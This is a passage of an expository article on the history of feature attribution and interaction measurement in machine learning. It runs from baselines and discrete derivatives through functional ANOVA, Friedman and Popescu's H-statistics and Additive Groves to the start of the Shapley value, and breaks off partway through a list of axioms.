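# Explaining neural network predictions by single features and by interactions: a history of feature attribution

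## What an attribution and an interaction are

Feature attribution is a family of methods for explaining a machine learning model's output by giving credit to parts of its input. Suppose a hospital's model puts a patient at high risk of readmission, and a doctor wants to know how much the patient's age, blood pressure and last diagnosis contributed. An attribution method produces numbers for these contributions, usually one for each part of the input. The best-known methods date from the 2010s, when neural networks came into wide use, but their mathematics comes from the statistics of field experiments in the 1920s and from a 1953 result in game theory on dividing a joint payoff among players. Statisticians and game theorists also worked out how to measure effects that arise only in combination, and much recent research on attribution has returned to that problem.

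A model here is a function f that takes an input x = (x1, ..., xd) and returns one number, such as a price, a probability or the score of one class. A feature is a part of the input that can receive credit, such as a column in a table of patients, a word in a sentence or a patch of pixels in a photograph. An attribution is a number for how much a feature, or a group of features, contributed to one prediction. An attribution to one feature is a single-feature score. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) explains that most methods for producing single-feature scores try to divide up a difference, f(x) − f(x'), where x' is a reference input. These scores therefore depend on which reference input someone chooses.

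### Making a feature absent

The natural way to find what a feature contributed is to run the model without it. But a model built for forty columns can't run on thirty-nine, so the removed value has to be replaced with something. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, catalogued 26 explanation methods that simulate the removal of features, and much of the difference between them is in what replacement they use.

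The simplest filler is zero, which can mean a zero in the column, a black patch in the image, or a vector of zeros in place of a word. Some methods use grey pixels or the column's average, and for text there is often a mask or padding token that can take the word's place. These fillers are all hard to defend as neutral. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) makes this point for images, where pixels cannot simply be left out, and where black is popular because of a loose idea that inputs near zero mean nothing. Black pixels can be evidence, as they are in a photograph of a black cat. *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models* (2023) warns that language models, too, may behave erratically on inputs that contain such fillers.

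Averaging over many replacement values avoids the need to find a single neutral one. The method draws the values from the data, runs the model on each resulting input and takes the mean of the outputs. If it draws them without regard to the remaining features (the marginal distribution), some inputs will be unrealistic, such as a toddler two metres tall. It can instead draw only values that fit the remaining features (the conditional distribution). This keeps the inputs realistic, but the distribution is harder to estimate, and the remaining features then carry information about the missing one.

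The baseline is the reference input, or distribution of inputs, that represents the absence of features. The value function, v(S), gives the model's output when only the features in a set S are present. With every feature present, it returns the ordinary prediction. The marginal and conditional value functions agree in general only when the features are independent. Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution is free of assumptions.

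### Main effects and interactions

An additive model is a sum of functions of one feature each:

f(x) = c + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + ... + fd(xd)

Each term after the constant is a main effect, the part of the output that depends on one feature regardless of the others. A main effect can be nonlinear. *Beyond Interaction Scores* (Gao and Sun, 2026) gives an example in which the output is 100, 90 and 70 as x1 goes from 1 to 3 while x2 is 0, and 120, 110 and 90 while x2 is 1. The effect of x1 is nonlinear, since the output falls by 10 and then by 20, but raising x2 always adds 20. If the final 90 were 130 instead, raising x2 would add 60 when x1 is 3 and 20 otherwise, and no choice of main effects could reproduce the six numbers.

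Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, define an interaction by its absence. Two features do not interact if f is the sum of two functions, one that omits the first feature and one that omits the second. Three features have no joint interaction if f is the sum of three functions, each omitting one of the three. In general, an interaction among a group of features is the part of the output that cannot be written as a sum of functions that each omit one member of the group. The order of an interaction is the number of features in the group, and an additive model of order n allows terms with up to n features. If three features interact jointly, every pair of them also interacts, because if some pair did not, f would be the sum of two functions, and adding a third function equal to zero would meet the condition for no joint interaction.

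In ordinary regression an interaction usually takes the form of a product, such as w·x1·x2, and it is easy to take the product for the definition. Tsang, Enouen and Liu (2021), in *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction*, give sin(x1 + x2) as a counterexample. It contains no product, and the features only meet in a sum. Suppose all the same that it equalled f1(x1) + f2(x2). Let each feature take the values 0 and π/2. Start with the output when both are at π/2, subtract the two outputs with only one feature at π/2, and add the output with both at 0. For any additive function the result is zero, because each value of f1 and f2 enters once with a plus and once with a minus. For the sine it is

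sin(π) − sin(π/2) − sin(π/2) + sin(0) = 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2

so the two features interact. The sum inside the brackets is additive, and the curve around it ties the features together. ReLU, the function that sets negative numbers to zero, has the same effect on a sum of features. Many neural networks apply it at every layer, so interactions are hard for them to avoid.

### A worked pair: "not good"

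Take a sentiment model, which scores a text from negative to positive, and let a blank stand for an absent word. Suppose its scores for the text "not good" are these:

| Words present | Score |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| "not" | 0 |
| "good" | +2 |
| "not good" | −2 |

The discrete derivative of the pair is the same four-term sum as for the sine:

v(not, good) − v(not) − v(good) + v(none) = −2 − 0 − 2 + 0 = −4

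Adding the words' separate effects gives 0 + 2 = +2, but the actual score is 4 lower. This −4 is also the change in one word's effect when the other is present. "Good" adds 2 to the score of an empty text but subtracts 2 if the text already contains "not". The change is the same for "not", which has no effect by itself but lowers the score by 4 next to "good". Epidemiologists do the same arithmetic with disease risks under two exposures and call the result the interaction contrast, as described in *Identification of an additive interaction using parameter regularization and model selection*.

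Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, write the discrete derivative for any group S, in the presence of other features T, as

Δ_S(T) = Σ over L ⊆ S of (−1)^(|S| − |L|) · v(T ∪ L)

For three features a, b and c with nothing else present, the discrete derivative is v(abc) − v(ab) − v(ac) − v(bc) + v(a) + v(b) + v(c) − v(none). Its value can depend on the context T. For example, in the function x1·x2·x3 with a baseline of zero, the discrete derivative of x1 and x2 is zero when x3 is absent and x1·x2·x3 when x3 is present. To get a single number for the pair, one must therefore choose which contexts to count and how to weight them.

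The main effects and the interaction also depend on the baseline, even when the model and the prediction stay the same. For f = x1·x2 at the point (3, 2), a baseline of (0, 0) gives no main effects and an interaction of 6. A baseline of (1, 1), where the output is 1, gives main effects of 2 and 1 and an interaction of 2.

There are several ways to explain "not good" with one number per word. Adding each word to an empty text gives 0 for "not" and +2 for "good", so the total has the wrong sign. Removing each word from the full text gives −4 and −2, which add up to −6, three times the correct total of −2. The Shapley value, the rule from game theory behind many current methods, averages the two results for each word. This gives −2 for "not" and 0 for "good", which add up to the correct total. But "good" would also get 0 from a model that ignored it. Here it gets 0 because its main effect of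 +2 and its half of the interaction cancel out. *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (2022) shows such a cancellation in a boosted-tree model of two features.

### Detecting an interaction and giving it credit

A nonzero discrete derivative is good evidence that two features interact, but it is less clear whether it gives the pair the right amount of credit. Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, object that its sign can be misleading, using the pair "bad" and "awful" as an example. Suppose the words score −2 and −3 alone, −4 together, and 0 when both are absent. The discrete derivative is −4 + 2 + 3 + 0 = +1, because each word lowers the score less when the other is present. Displaying that number would make the pair look favourable. Tsang and colleagues instead give the pair v(bad, awful) − v(none) = −4. This fits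 a reader's intuition, but it includes both words' main effects, so it no longer isolates the effect of combining them.

Features that act in different ways can also have interactions of the same size. Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, compares an OR of two on/off features, both on, with an AND of two such features, only one on. With the average over the four possible inputs as the baseline, the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0.75 = −0.25 for the OR and 0 − 0.5 − 0 + 0.25 = −0.25 for the AND. In the OR, either feature makes the other unnecessary, while in the AND, the feature that is off prevents the other from having any effect.

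### One prediction or a whole dataset

All these examples are local, meaning that each explains a single prediction. A global explanation describes a model's behaviour over a dataset, for instance how much its predictions vary with a feature or how much worse they become without it. A simple average of local interactions can hide them because positive and negative values cancel. If "bad" scores −2 and "not bad" scores +2, the discrete derivative for that pair is +4. Averaging it with the −4 for "not good" gives zero, although "not" reverses the other word in both texts. Friedman and Popescu's H-statistic, a global measure, uses squared deviations, which cannot cancel.

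### Correlation, scale and the world outside the model

Correlation is a relation among the features and does not depend on the model. Height and weight are correlated, but a model that adds them has no interaction. A model can also have an interaction between independent features. For example, if a model returns 1 when two fair coin flips match and 0 otherwise, the flips affect its output only through their interaction.

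A conditional value function can assign an interaction to a model that only adds its features. Take f = x1 + x2, where both features have mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5 and follow a normal distribution, and explain the point (1, 1). Knowing that x1 is 1 raises the expected value of x2 to 0.5, and the reverse is also true, so the value for each feature alone is 1.5. The discrete derivative is then 2 − 1.5 − 1.5 + 0 = −1, whereas with the marginal value function it is 0. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) concludes more generally that some interactions belong to a particular way of splitting up a function and are not fundamental to the function.

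Whether two features interact also depends on the scale of the output. Suppose the risk of a disease is 1 percent with neither of two exposures, 2 percent with one, 3 percent with the other and 6 percent with both. The interaction contrast is 6 − 2 − 3 + 1 = 2 percentage points. On a logarithmic scale it is zero, because the exposures multiply the risk by two and by three. For models of patient survival whose effects multiply the hazard (the momentary rate of death), *Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models* (2026) finds that only the logarithm of the hazard shows the true interactions without artefacts from the transformation.

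A model can contain an interaction that is absent from the process that produced the data. Friedman and Popescu warned that even a highly accurate model can contain substantial interactions of this kind when its features are strongly correlated. If x2 is almost a copy of x1, then x1 squared and x1·x2 are almost equal on every row, so a model can fit the data about equally well with either term. Noise also produces such interactions. According to Gao and Sun, a fitted model has some interaction on nearly every pair of features, even when the data have none. They trained two models with the same algorithm on separate parts of a French motor insurance dataset. The strongest interaction in one model was between a vehicle's age and its brand, and the other model reproduced 78 percent of its pattern. For the fifth strongest, between vehicle age and region, the figure was 3 percent. Comparing models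 this way filters out noise, but an interaction that comes from correlated features can appear in both models.

Changing an input shows how the model responds, but not what would happen if the real quantity changed. Raising the blood pressure in a patient's record, for example, doesn't show how higher blood pressure would affect the patient's health. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) makes this distinction for methods that replace absent features with values drawn from a marginal distribution. These methods intervene on the model's inputs without changing the quantities those inputs represent.

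### When is one number per feature enough?

For an additive model with a fixed baseline, one number per feature is enough. The d scores are the main effects, and adding any subset of them to the baseline output gives the exact value of v for that subset. For other models, how much more is needed, if any, depends on the size of their interactions and on what the reader wants to do with the explanation. One score per feature is enough for any model if the scores only have to add up to the prediction. But a reader who wants to know what would happen if the word "not" were missing can't get this from the Shapley values of −2 and 0, which would lead them to expect a score of 0 when the model gives +2.

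Adding interactions can make an explanation very long, because an input with d features has d(d − 1)/2 pairs. An input of 1,000 features, about the number of words in a short article, has 499,500 pairs and 166,167,000 triples. Few people could read such a list, and producing it for a large model takes a lot of computation. *SPEX* (2025) describes a method that can handle more than 1,000 features, but the method relies on most of the possible interactions being negligible and can fail when they are not.

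## Statistics, 1926 to 2008: from factorial experiments to the H-statistic

The statistical study of interactions began in agriculture. In the 1920s Ronald Fisher worked at Rothamsted Experimental Station in England, where his department was trying to make field trials more precise. *The arrangement of field experiments* (Fisher, 1926) was his first attempt to set out principles for designing them. Fisher favoured factorial experiments, which include every combination of the treatments. According to Tsang and colleagues, researchers at Rothamsted had used such designs as early as 1843, but many people still thought it best to investigate one question at a time. Fisher argued that only a factorial experiment gives any information about interactions.

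### From field plots to the analysis of variance

Suppose a plot of land yields 20 units of grain without fertiliser, 22 with nitrogen and 21 with phosphate. An experimenter who varies one factor at a time has only these three results, and would add the two gains and expect 23 units from both fertilisers together. If the real yield is 30, the interaction is 30 − 22 − 21 + 20 = 7 units, which the experimenter can find only by testing both fertilisers on the same plot.

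Factorial experiments also make better use of the land. With twelve plots, an experimenter who varies one fertiliser at a time can give four plots to each of the three treatments, so each fertiliser's effect comes from comparing four plots with four others. A factorial experiment gives three plots to each of the four combinations. Six plots then have nitrogen and six do not, and the same twelve plots also split six against six for phosphate. The estimates of both average effects are therefore more precise, and the experimenter can estimate the interaction without extra plots.

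Two-way analysis of variance (ANOVA), which Fisher published in 1925, tests for an interaction in such a table. It subtracts the row and column means from each cell's mean and adds back the mean of the whole table. For the plots with both fertilisers, this gives 30 − 26 − 25.5 + 23.25 = 1.75. This is a quarter of the earlier 7 because ANOVA measures effects from the average of the four combinations instead of from the unfertilised plot. The test then compares the size of these leftovers with the variation among plots that had the same treatment.

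An experiment with only one plot per combination has no such variation to compare with. In 1949 John Tukey got around this by assuming that the interaction has a particular shape, a constant times the row's effect times the column's effect. Only the constant then has to be estimated, and the remaining variation in the table can be used to estimate the noise. However, the test can miss interactions of other shapes. In the earlier example of a model that checks whether two coin flips match, all the row and column effects are zero, so their products are also zero and the test cannot detect the interaction.

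Statisticians disagreed about whether an interaction makes sense without main effects. *Inference from Randomized (Factorial) Experiments* (Bailey, 2017) traces the concept of marginality to Fisher's explanation of interactions. John Nelder made it a principle in 1977, arguing that an analysis should not separate an interaction from the main effects of its features. In 1992, Hamada and Wu proposed that an interaction is important only if at least one of its features is important by itself. This rule is sensible for planning experiments, but a trained model can break it, as in the coin-flip example.

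### The functional ANOVA decomposition

A trained model has no field plots, but ANOVA's subtractions still work if averages over a distribution of inputs replace the averages over plots. Wassily Hoeffding developed the mathematics in the 1940s, and Ilya Sobol later used it to divide the variance of a computer model's output among its inputs. The functional ANOVA decomposition writes a model as

f(x) = g0 + Σ g_j(x_j) + Σ g_jk(x_j, x_k) + ... + g_12...d(x)

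with one term for every subset of the d features, or 2^d terms in all. The constant g0 comes first, then the main effects, then the pairs, and so on.

The formula alone does not determine the terms. The product x1·x2 can count as a single interaction, but it also equals (x1 − 1)(x2 − 1) + x1 + x2 − 1, which has two main effects and a constant. The decomposition therefore needs a further condition: every term after the constant must average to zero over each of its own features while the others stay fixed. If the features are independent, only one set of terms meets this condition. Its first members are

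g0 = E[f]

g_j = E[f | x_j] − g0

g_jk = E[f | x_j, x_k] − g_j − g_k − g0

where E[f | x_j] is the average output for a given value of x_j. All the terms are then uncorrelated with each other, so the variance of f is the sum of their variances. A Sobol index is one term's share of that total.

The terms depend on the distribution of the inputs. The textbook chapter *Functional Decomposition* gives the example 2 + e^x1 − x2 + x1·x2. If the two features are independent and both have mean 0, the interaction is x1·x2. If x2 has mean 1 instead, the interaction is x1·(x2 − 1), and the remaining x1 from the product joins the main effect of the first feature.

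When features depend on each other, the formulas above no longer give uncorrelated terms. In 2007, Giles Hooker proposed a generalised version that only requires each term to be uncorrelated with functions of only some of its own features. Under this rule, x1 + x2 has no interaction, however strongly the two features are correlated. *Understanding black-box models with dependent inputs through a generalization of Hoeffding’s decomposition* (2023) proves that a unique decomposition exists for dependent features under two conditions, which rule out perfect functional dependence and degenerate forms of statistical dependence. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues say that finding a tractable form of the decomposition and estimating it from data are both still challenging.

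### Partial dependence

*Predictive learning via rule ensembles* measures one interaction at a time instead of computing the full decomposition. The paper introduces RuleFit, a model that adds up simple rules and linear terms. The rules come from decision trees, which descend from a 1959 method of finding interactions by splitting data into subsets. But Friedman and Popescu's interaction measures need only a model's predictions, so they also work for a neural network.

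The measures use partial dependence, which Friedman had introduced in 2001. The partial dependence on a set S of features is the model's average output when those features have given values and the rest vary as they do in the data:

F_S(x_S) = E[f(x_S, x_rest)], with the average taken over x_rest

The partial dependence of a house-price model on floor area at 100 square metres is the model's average output over all the rows of the data when the area is set to 100 in every row and the other columns are left alone. Repeating this for other areas gives a curve, which is the marginal value function of the previous section evaluated at all the values of a feature. Friedman and Popescu then shift each curve, and the model's output, to have a mean of zero over the data.

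Suppose now that features j and k do not interact. By definition, f is the sum of a function a that omits x_j and a function b that omits x_k. Averaging over all the other features turns a into some function A(x_k) and b into some function B(x_j), so F_jk is A(x_k) + B(x_j). For the partial dependence on x_j alone, the average also runs over x_k. Then a contributes only a constant and b still contributes B(x_j). In the same way, F_k is A(x_k) plus a constant. Shifting the curves to mean zero removes the constants, which leaves

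F_jk(x_j, x_k) = F_j(x_j) + F_k(x_k)

This argument does not require the features to be independent, so partial dependence never shows an interaction in an additive model, whereas the conditional value function can.

### The H-statistics

The pairwise H-statistic measures how far a model departs from this equation:

H²_jk = Σ [F_jk(x_j, x_k) − F_j(x_j) − F_k(x_k)]² / Σ F_jk(x_j, x_k)²

Both sums run over the rows of the dataset. The result is 0 if the features do not interact. It is 1 if the partial dependence on each feature alone is flat, so the pair affects the average prediction only through the interaction. With independent features, the expression in square brackets is the pair's discrete derivative under the marginal value function, the same four-term sum as for "not good". It also equals the functional ANOVA term g_jk.

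A second statistic tests one feature against all the others together. If x_j interacts with nothing, f is the sum of its partial dependence on x_j and its partial dependence on everything else, so

H²_j = Σ [f(x) − F_j(x_j) − F_rest(x_rest)]² / Σ f(x)²

For three features, the statistic subtracts whatever the pairs and single features already explain:

H²_jkl = Σ [F_jkl − F_jk − F_jl − F_kl + F_j + F_k + F_l]² / Σ F_jkl²

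Friedman and Popescu use the statistics in sequence. They first look for features with a high H_j, then find which other features each one interacts with. When a feature interacts with more than one other, they test for a three-way interaction.

The product f = x1·x2 shows how much the result depends on the data. Let the features be independent, with variance 1 and means m1 and m2. The centred partial dependences are then

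F_12 = x1·x2 − m1·m2

F_1 = m2·(x1 − m1)

F_2 = m1·(x2 − m2)

Subtracting the last two from the first leaves (x1 − m1)(x2 − m2), which has variance 1 whatever the means are. The variance of F_12 is 1 + m1² + m2², so H² = 1/(1 + m1² + m2²).

| Means of x1 and x2 | Variance from main effects | Variance from the interaction | H² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 3 and 3 | 18 | 1 | 1/19 |

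The model is the same in each row. When the data lie far from zero, raising x1 nearly always raises the output by a similar amount, so the main effects can account for most of the variation. The H-statistic therefore depends on both the model and the dataset, and two hospitals could get different values from the same model.

Averaging can also hide a pair's interaction. In f = x1·x2·x3, all three pairs interact by the definition in the previous section. But if the features are independent with mean 0, the partial dependence on x1 and x2 is zero everywhere, because it equals x1·x2 times the mean of x3. The pairwise statistic becomes 0/0, while H_1 and the three-way statistic both equal 1. An analyst who tests triples only after finding interacting pairs would miss this interaction, although the high values of H_1, H_2 and H_3 would be a warning.

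### How large is H when there is no interaction?

Because noise alone can put interactions into a fitted model, Friedman and Popescu work out what H-statistics to expect when the data contain none, using a parametric bootstrap, which generates artificial datasets from a fitted model:

1. Fit an additive model to the real data. In RuleFit this means allowing each tree only one split, so that no rule involves two features.
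2. Make an artificial outcome for each row by adding the additive model's prediction for that row to its error on another row, chosen by shuffling. For yes-or-no outcomes, draw the answer at random with the probability that the additive model gives.
3. Train a full model on the artificial data, with the same settings as the original model.
4. Compute the H-statistics of this new model.

Repeating the last three steps gives a range of H values for artificial data that keep the real features and all their correlations but contain no true interaction. If the original H is far above this range, noise is an unlikely explanation.

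The textbook chapter *Feature Interaction* objects that the test works only for types of model that can be restricted to have no interactions. This is a little too strict, since Friedman and Popescu allow the additive model to come from another technique. But the test requires the training data and many rounds of retraining, so someone who has only a finished model can't use it.

### The 2008 experiments

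To try the statistics on a known function, Friedman and Popescu simulated 5,000 cases with 100 features, of which only eight affected the outcome:

9·exp(−3(1 − x1)²)·exp(−3(1 − x2)²)·exp(−3(1 − x3)²) − 0.8·exp(−2(x4 − x5)) + 2·sin²(π·x6) − 2.5·(x7 − x8)

The first three features have a three-way interaction, the next two interact as a pair, and the last three act alone. The standard deviation of the added noise was half that of the function. Friedman and Popescu trained three versions of their model and measured each one's average absolute error, divided by the error from always guessing the median.

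| Model | Error on new data | Error against the true function |
|---|---|---|
| Interactions allowed | 0.49 | 0.18 |
| Main effects only | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| Linear terms only | 0.69 | 0.58 |

Noise that no model could predict inflates the errors on new data. When error was measured against the true function, which is known only in a simulation, the model that allowed interactions had 58 percent less error than the model with main effects alone.

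The H-statistics then recovered the function's interactions. After subtracting the average from ten bootstrap runs, Friedman and Popescu found strong interactions for x1, x2 and x3, weaker ones for x4 and x5, and none for the other five features they examined. The pairwise statistics linked x1 to x2 and x3, and x4 only to x5. The three-way statistic confirmed that x1, x2 and x3 interact as a group. This was an easy test because the function has strong interactions among some features and none among others. Friedman and Popescu acknowledge that real problems are seldom so clear-cut.

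On real data the gain was smaller. For house values in 506 Boston neighbourhoods, the error was 0.33 with interactions, 0.37 with main effects only and 0.49 for the linear model, so most of the improvement over the linear model came from allowing single features to have curved effects. The number of rooms interacted with air pollution and the pupil-teacher ratio. The share of lower-status residents interacted with pollution and distance to employment centres. Neither the number of rooms nor the share of lower-status residents showed evidence of a three-way interaction.

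### Correlated features and impossible inputs

Friedman and Popescu try to prevent spurious interactions between nearly identical features while the model is being trained. At each branching point, a decision tree chooses the feature whose split most improves the predictions. RuleFit can multiply this improvement by a number κ greater than 1 for any feature the tree has already used higher on the same branch, which makes a near-copy of that feature less likely to end up in the same rule. They recommend the largest κ that does not make predictions worse on held-out data. The method works only for models made of trees, not for neural networks.

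Correlation between features can also hide a real interaction. Sorokina, Caruana and colleagues (2008), in *Detecting Statistical Interactions with Additive Groves of Trees*, point out that when two features are nearly identical, a model may sometimes use one and sometimes the other. An interaction with a third feature then splits into two weaker ones. With many correlated features, the resulting interactions can become too weak to detect.

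Partial dependence has a further problem with correlated features, because it runs the model on combinations that never occur. For example, two on/off features might be identical in every row and on in a quarter of the rows, with a model that returns 0 when both are off and 1 when both are on. The data don't constrain the model's output when only one feature is on, but the partial dependence of each feature includes that output. H² is 0 if the model returns 0.5 for these mismatched inputs, 0.25 if it returns 0, and 6.25 if it returns 3, although all three models make the same prediction for every row in the dataset. H² can therefore exceed 1, which cannot happen with independent features.

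Sorokina and colleagues produced the effect with RuleFit. They generated data from x1³ + x2³, which has no interaction, with both features spread evenly between −10 and 10. RuleFit's estimate of the interaction was 0.0243. When they removed all the points where both features were positive, the estimate rose to 0.0824, although the function had not changed, because the model now had to extrapolate into the region without data.

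The bootstrap should catch such cases, since the artificial datasets have the same empty regions. Sorokina and colleagues tested this on five noise-free datasets generated from x1² + x2², which has no interaction, with 50 bootstrap samples for each. In three of the five, RuleFit's estimate lay more than three standard deviations from the bootstrap average, a false alarm. The lack of noise may have made false alarms more likely than usual, because with hardly any errors to shuffle, the artificial datasets are very similar and even a tiny excess can pass the threshold. Still, the result is a reason to look at the size of H as well as its significance. Hooker instead gives little weight to inputs from sparse regions, but this requires separately estimating how common each combination of features is, which is difficult with many features.

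### Negligible effects and slow computation

The pairwise statistic divides by the variation due to the pair itself, so it can be high for a pair that hardly affects the prediction. In f = 10·x3 + 0.01·x1·x2, with independent features of mean 0 and variance 1, H² for x1 and x2 is 1, the same as if the product were the whole model. Friedman and Popescu suggested either computing the statistic only for features that are important to the model or replacing the denominator with the variation of the whole model, which brings H² here down to about one in a million. They kept the original denominator for cases where an analyst also wants to find weak interactions.

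Mayer (2025), in *Interaction Statistics*, the manual of the software package hstats, recommends dropping the denominator and taking the square root of the average squared interaction. In the example, this gives 0.01, in the same units as the prediction. The result is easier to compare between pairs, but it is no longer a proportion.

The H-statistic is slow to compute because the partial dependence at each row is an average over all the rows. For n rows, the chapter *Feature Interaction* gives a worst case of 2n² predictions for one pair of features and 3n² for one feature against the rest. With 5,000 rows, a single pair can take 50 million predictions. Using a random sample of the rows is much faster, but the results vary from one sample to the next, so the chapter advises repeating the calculation to see whether they are stable.

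### Additive Groves: retraining without the interaction

Sorokina and colleagues test for interactions without using partial dependence. They train one model without restrictions and another that cannot contain an interaction between x_i and x_j, then compare their errors on new data. If the restricted model's error is higher by more than three standard deviations of the unrestricted model's error over ten training runs, they conclude that the two features interact.

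The interaction is hard to forbid without also harming the model in other ways. In a single decision tree, two features can interact only if both appear on the same branch, so one could forbid the tree to use x_j below x_i. But if both features matter and x_i comes first on every branch, the tree can never use x_j, and its predictions get worse even when the features do not interact. Additive Groves solves this by adding up several trees, each trained on the errors that the others leave. No tree may use both features, but one tree can use x_i and another x_j. Whenever the algorithm adds a tree, it trains one version without x_i and one without x_j, and keeps the better one.

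On a simulated function of ten features, the method first discarded two features and then tested all 28 pairs of the remaining eight. It found five strong interactions and a sixth just above the threshold, missed two weak ones and reported no false ones. It also reported no interactions in the datasets where RuleFit had wrongly found them. In records of house finches in the north-eastern United States, it found a three-way interaction between year, latitude and longitude. An eye disease had been spreading slowly across the region, so the effect of location on the number of birds changed from year to year.

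Correlated features are a problem for this method too. If x_k is nearly a copy of x_j, a tree that is not allowed to use x_j can use x_k instead, so the error does not rise and the method misses the interaction. Sorokina and colleagues therefore begin by removing every feature that the model can do without. Which of two near-copies they keep depends on the order in which the procedure tries them. The method also takes a lot of computation, because every pair requires a new model. It tests only those triples in which all three pairs interact, which saves some work.

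An H-statistic describes a particular trained model, including any mistakes it has learned, while Additive Groves trains its own models to test whether predicting the outcome requires the interaction. A biologist studying finches would want the Additive Groves test. It doesn't help someone who has to explain the predictions of an existing neural network, because the test doesn't use that network. Replacing the trees with neural networks isn't easy either, because, according to Sorokina and colleagues, forbidding interactions in a network with several layers splits it into separate smaller networks.

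### hstats and ORACLE

The H-statistic is still in use. The 2025 version of the R package hstats computes all three of Friedman and Popescu's statistics for most kinds of model. It adds an overall measure, the share of the variation in predictions that the main effects together leave unexplained. To limit computation, it uses at most 500 rows unless the user asks for more, computes pairwise values only for the five features with the highest H_j, and omits three-way statistics by default. Mayer also warns that values above 1 can occur when calculating partial dependence involves evaluating the model outside the range of the data.

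*ORACLE* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) uses tables like Fisher's to explain a neural network. The method divides each feature's range into a few bins, usually between three and seven, so that the network's inputs resemble the treatments of a factorial experiment. It then fits a sum of tables to the network's predictions, one for each feature and one for each pair, and shifts the numbers so that every row and column of a pair's table sums to zero. The typical size of the entries in a pair's table measures the strength of the interaction. The table also shows where in the two features' ranges the interaction occurs, which a single H-statistic cannot do.

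Kim and colleagues compared ORACLE with five methods based on the Shapley value. They used the ranking of pairs by the size of their functional ANOVA terms as the target. The scores below measure how well each method recovered the top five pairs, where 1 is perfect.

| Data | ORACLE | Best Shapley-based method | Worst Shapley-based method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated factorial experiment | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
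| Noise from aircraft wing sections | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Simulated robot arm | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| Image features from the network ResNet-18 | 0.72 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Text features from the language model BERT | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.86 |

On the three tabular datasets, ORACLE matched or beat the other methods, but the comparison favours it because the target is the functional ANOVA terms, which ORACLE estimates, while the Shapley-based methods measure something else. The results are also uncertain, because ORACLE's 95 percent confidence interval overlaps that of the best Shapley-based method in every row. On the wing data, a simpler version that averages the predictions for each pair separately scored 0.99, better than the full method. Binning also introduces error. Using nine bins per feature instead of five lowered the score on the same data from 0.98 to 0.85, because many cells contained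 too few cases.

On the image and text data, ORACLE did worse than all five competitors at estimating its own target. The features in these tests were eight numbers summarising a network's internal representation of an image or a news article, and each number mixes many properties of the input. Kim and colleagues suggest that the network's output varies too much within a bin for one value per cell to describe it. They recommend the method for tables with a small or moderate number of meaningful columns.

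Kim and colleagues' proof that ORACLE's terms are uncorrelated holds only for independent features, although they do not state independence as an assumption. ORACLE also models interactions only between pairs of features. In the robot-arm data, where ORACLE scored 0.99, Additive Groves had found an interaction among six of the eight joint angles, which no set of pairwise tables can represent.

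## Game theory, 1953 to 1999: the Shapley value and the first interaction index

The H-statistic measures interactions over a whole dataset, but it does not divide a single prediction among the features. The mathematics for this division comes from game theory, where the total to divide is money that several people earned together. Lloyd Shapley published the standard solution in 1953, in *A value for n-person games*. Game theory assumes players can put a value on every prospect. Shapley wanted these prospects to include playing another game, so he needed a number for what a game is worth to each player.

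In a cooperative game, a function v gives the amount that each group of players, or coalition, can secure on its own. The empty coalition gets 0. Shapley assumed that players measure their gains on a common scale and can transfer them freely, as with money.

Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, gives an example in which some players own a left glove and others a right one. A matching pair sells for a dollar, and a single glove is worthless. Suppose Ann has a left glove, and Bob and Carl each have a right one. Ann can earn a dollar with either Bob or Carl, Bob and Carl can earn nothing without her, and all three together still earn one dollar. How should they split it?

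### Averaging over orders of arrival

Paying each player what the full group would lose without them does not work in general, as Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham show in *The Shapley Value*. If a project earns 1 only when everyone takes part, the group would lose 1 without any one player, so each player would be owed 1, but there is only 1 to share among them. Removing each word from "not good" had the same problem.

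Shapley's solution is to let the players arrive one at a time, pay each the amount they add on arrival, and average over all possible orders. The three glove owners can arrive in six orders. Ann adds nothing in the two orders where she comes first and a dollar in the other four, so her value is 2/3. Bob adds a dollar only if Ann is already there and Carl is not, which happens in one order, so his value is 1/6. By symmetry, Carl's is also 1/6. In a competitive market the right gloves would be worth nothing, because there are too many of them, but under Shapley's rule their owners still get a little for their bargaining power.

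For a set N of n players, the Shapley value of player i is

φ_i = Σ over T ⊆ N∖i of [t!(n − t − 1)! / n!] · [v(T ∪ i) − v(T)]

where t is the number of players in T. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the players in T arrive before i, since those t players can arrive in t! orders and the players after i in (n − t − 1)! orders. Every coalition size from 0 to n − 1 gets the same total weight, 1/n.

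### From players to features

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2020) explain in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* how these terms apply to machine learning. The model is the game, the features are the players, and the attributions are the players' shares. The value function v from the first section gives the payoffs. A model's output is usually not zero when every feature is absent, so the amount to divide is v(N) − v(none). SHAP is the best-known attribution method that applies the Shapley value to features in this way.

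Game theorists often assume that two separate coalitions never lose by joining. Dehez (2015), in *On Harsanyi Dividends and Asymmetric Values*, considers this natural in most economic and social situations. The "not good" model violates this assumption, since the words score 0 and +2 separately but −2 together. The Shapley formula still works for such a model, but arguments about which deals people would accept do not apply to features. A person who could earn 2 alone would refuse a share of 0, whereas words do not choose whether to take part.

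### Four axioms and one solution

Averaging over orders may look like one reasonable choice among many. The usual argument for it is that no other rule satisfies all of these axioms:

- **Efficiency:** the shares add up to v(N) − v(none).
- **Symmetry:** two players who add the same amount to every coalition get the same share.
- **Linearity:** if a game's payoffs are the sum of the payoffs in two other games, each player's share is the sum of their shares in those games. Multiplying all payoffs by a constant multiplies the shares by it too.
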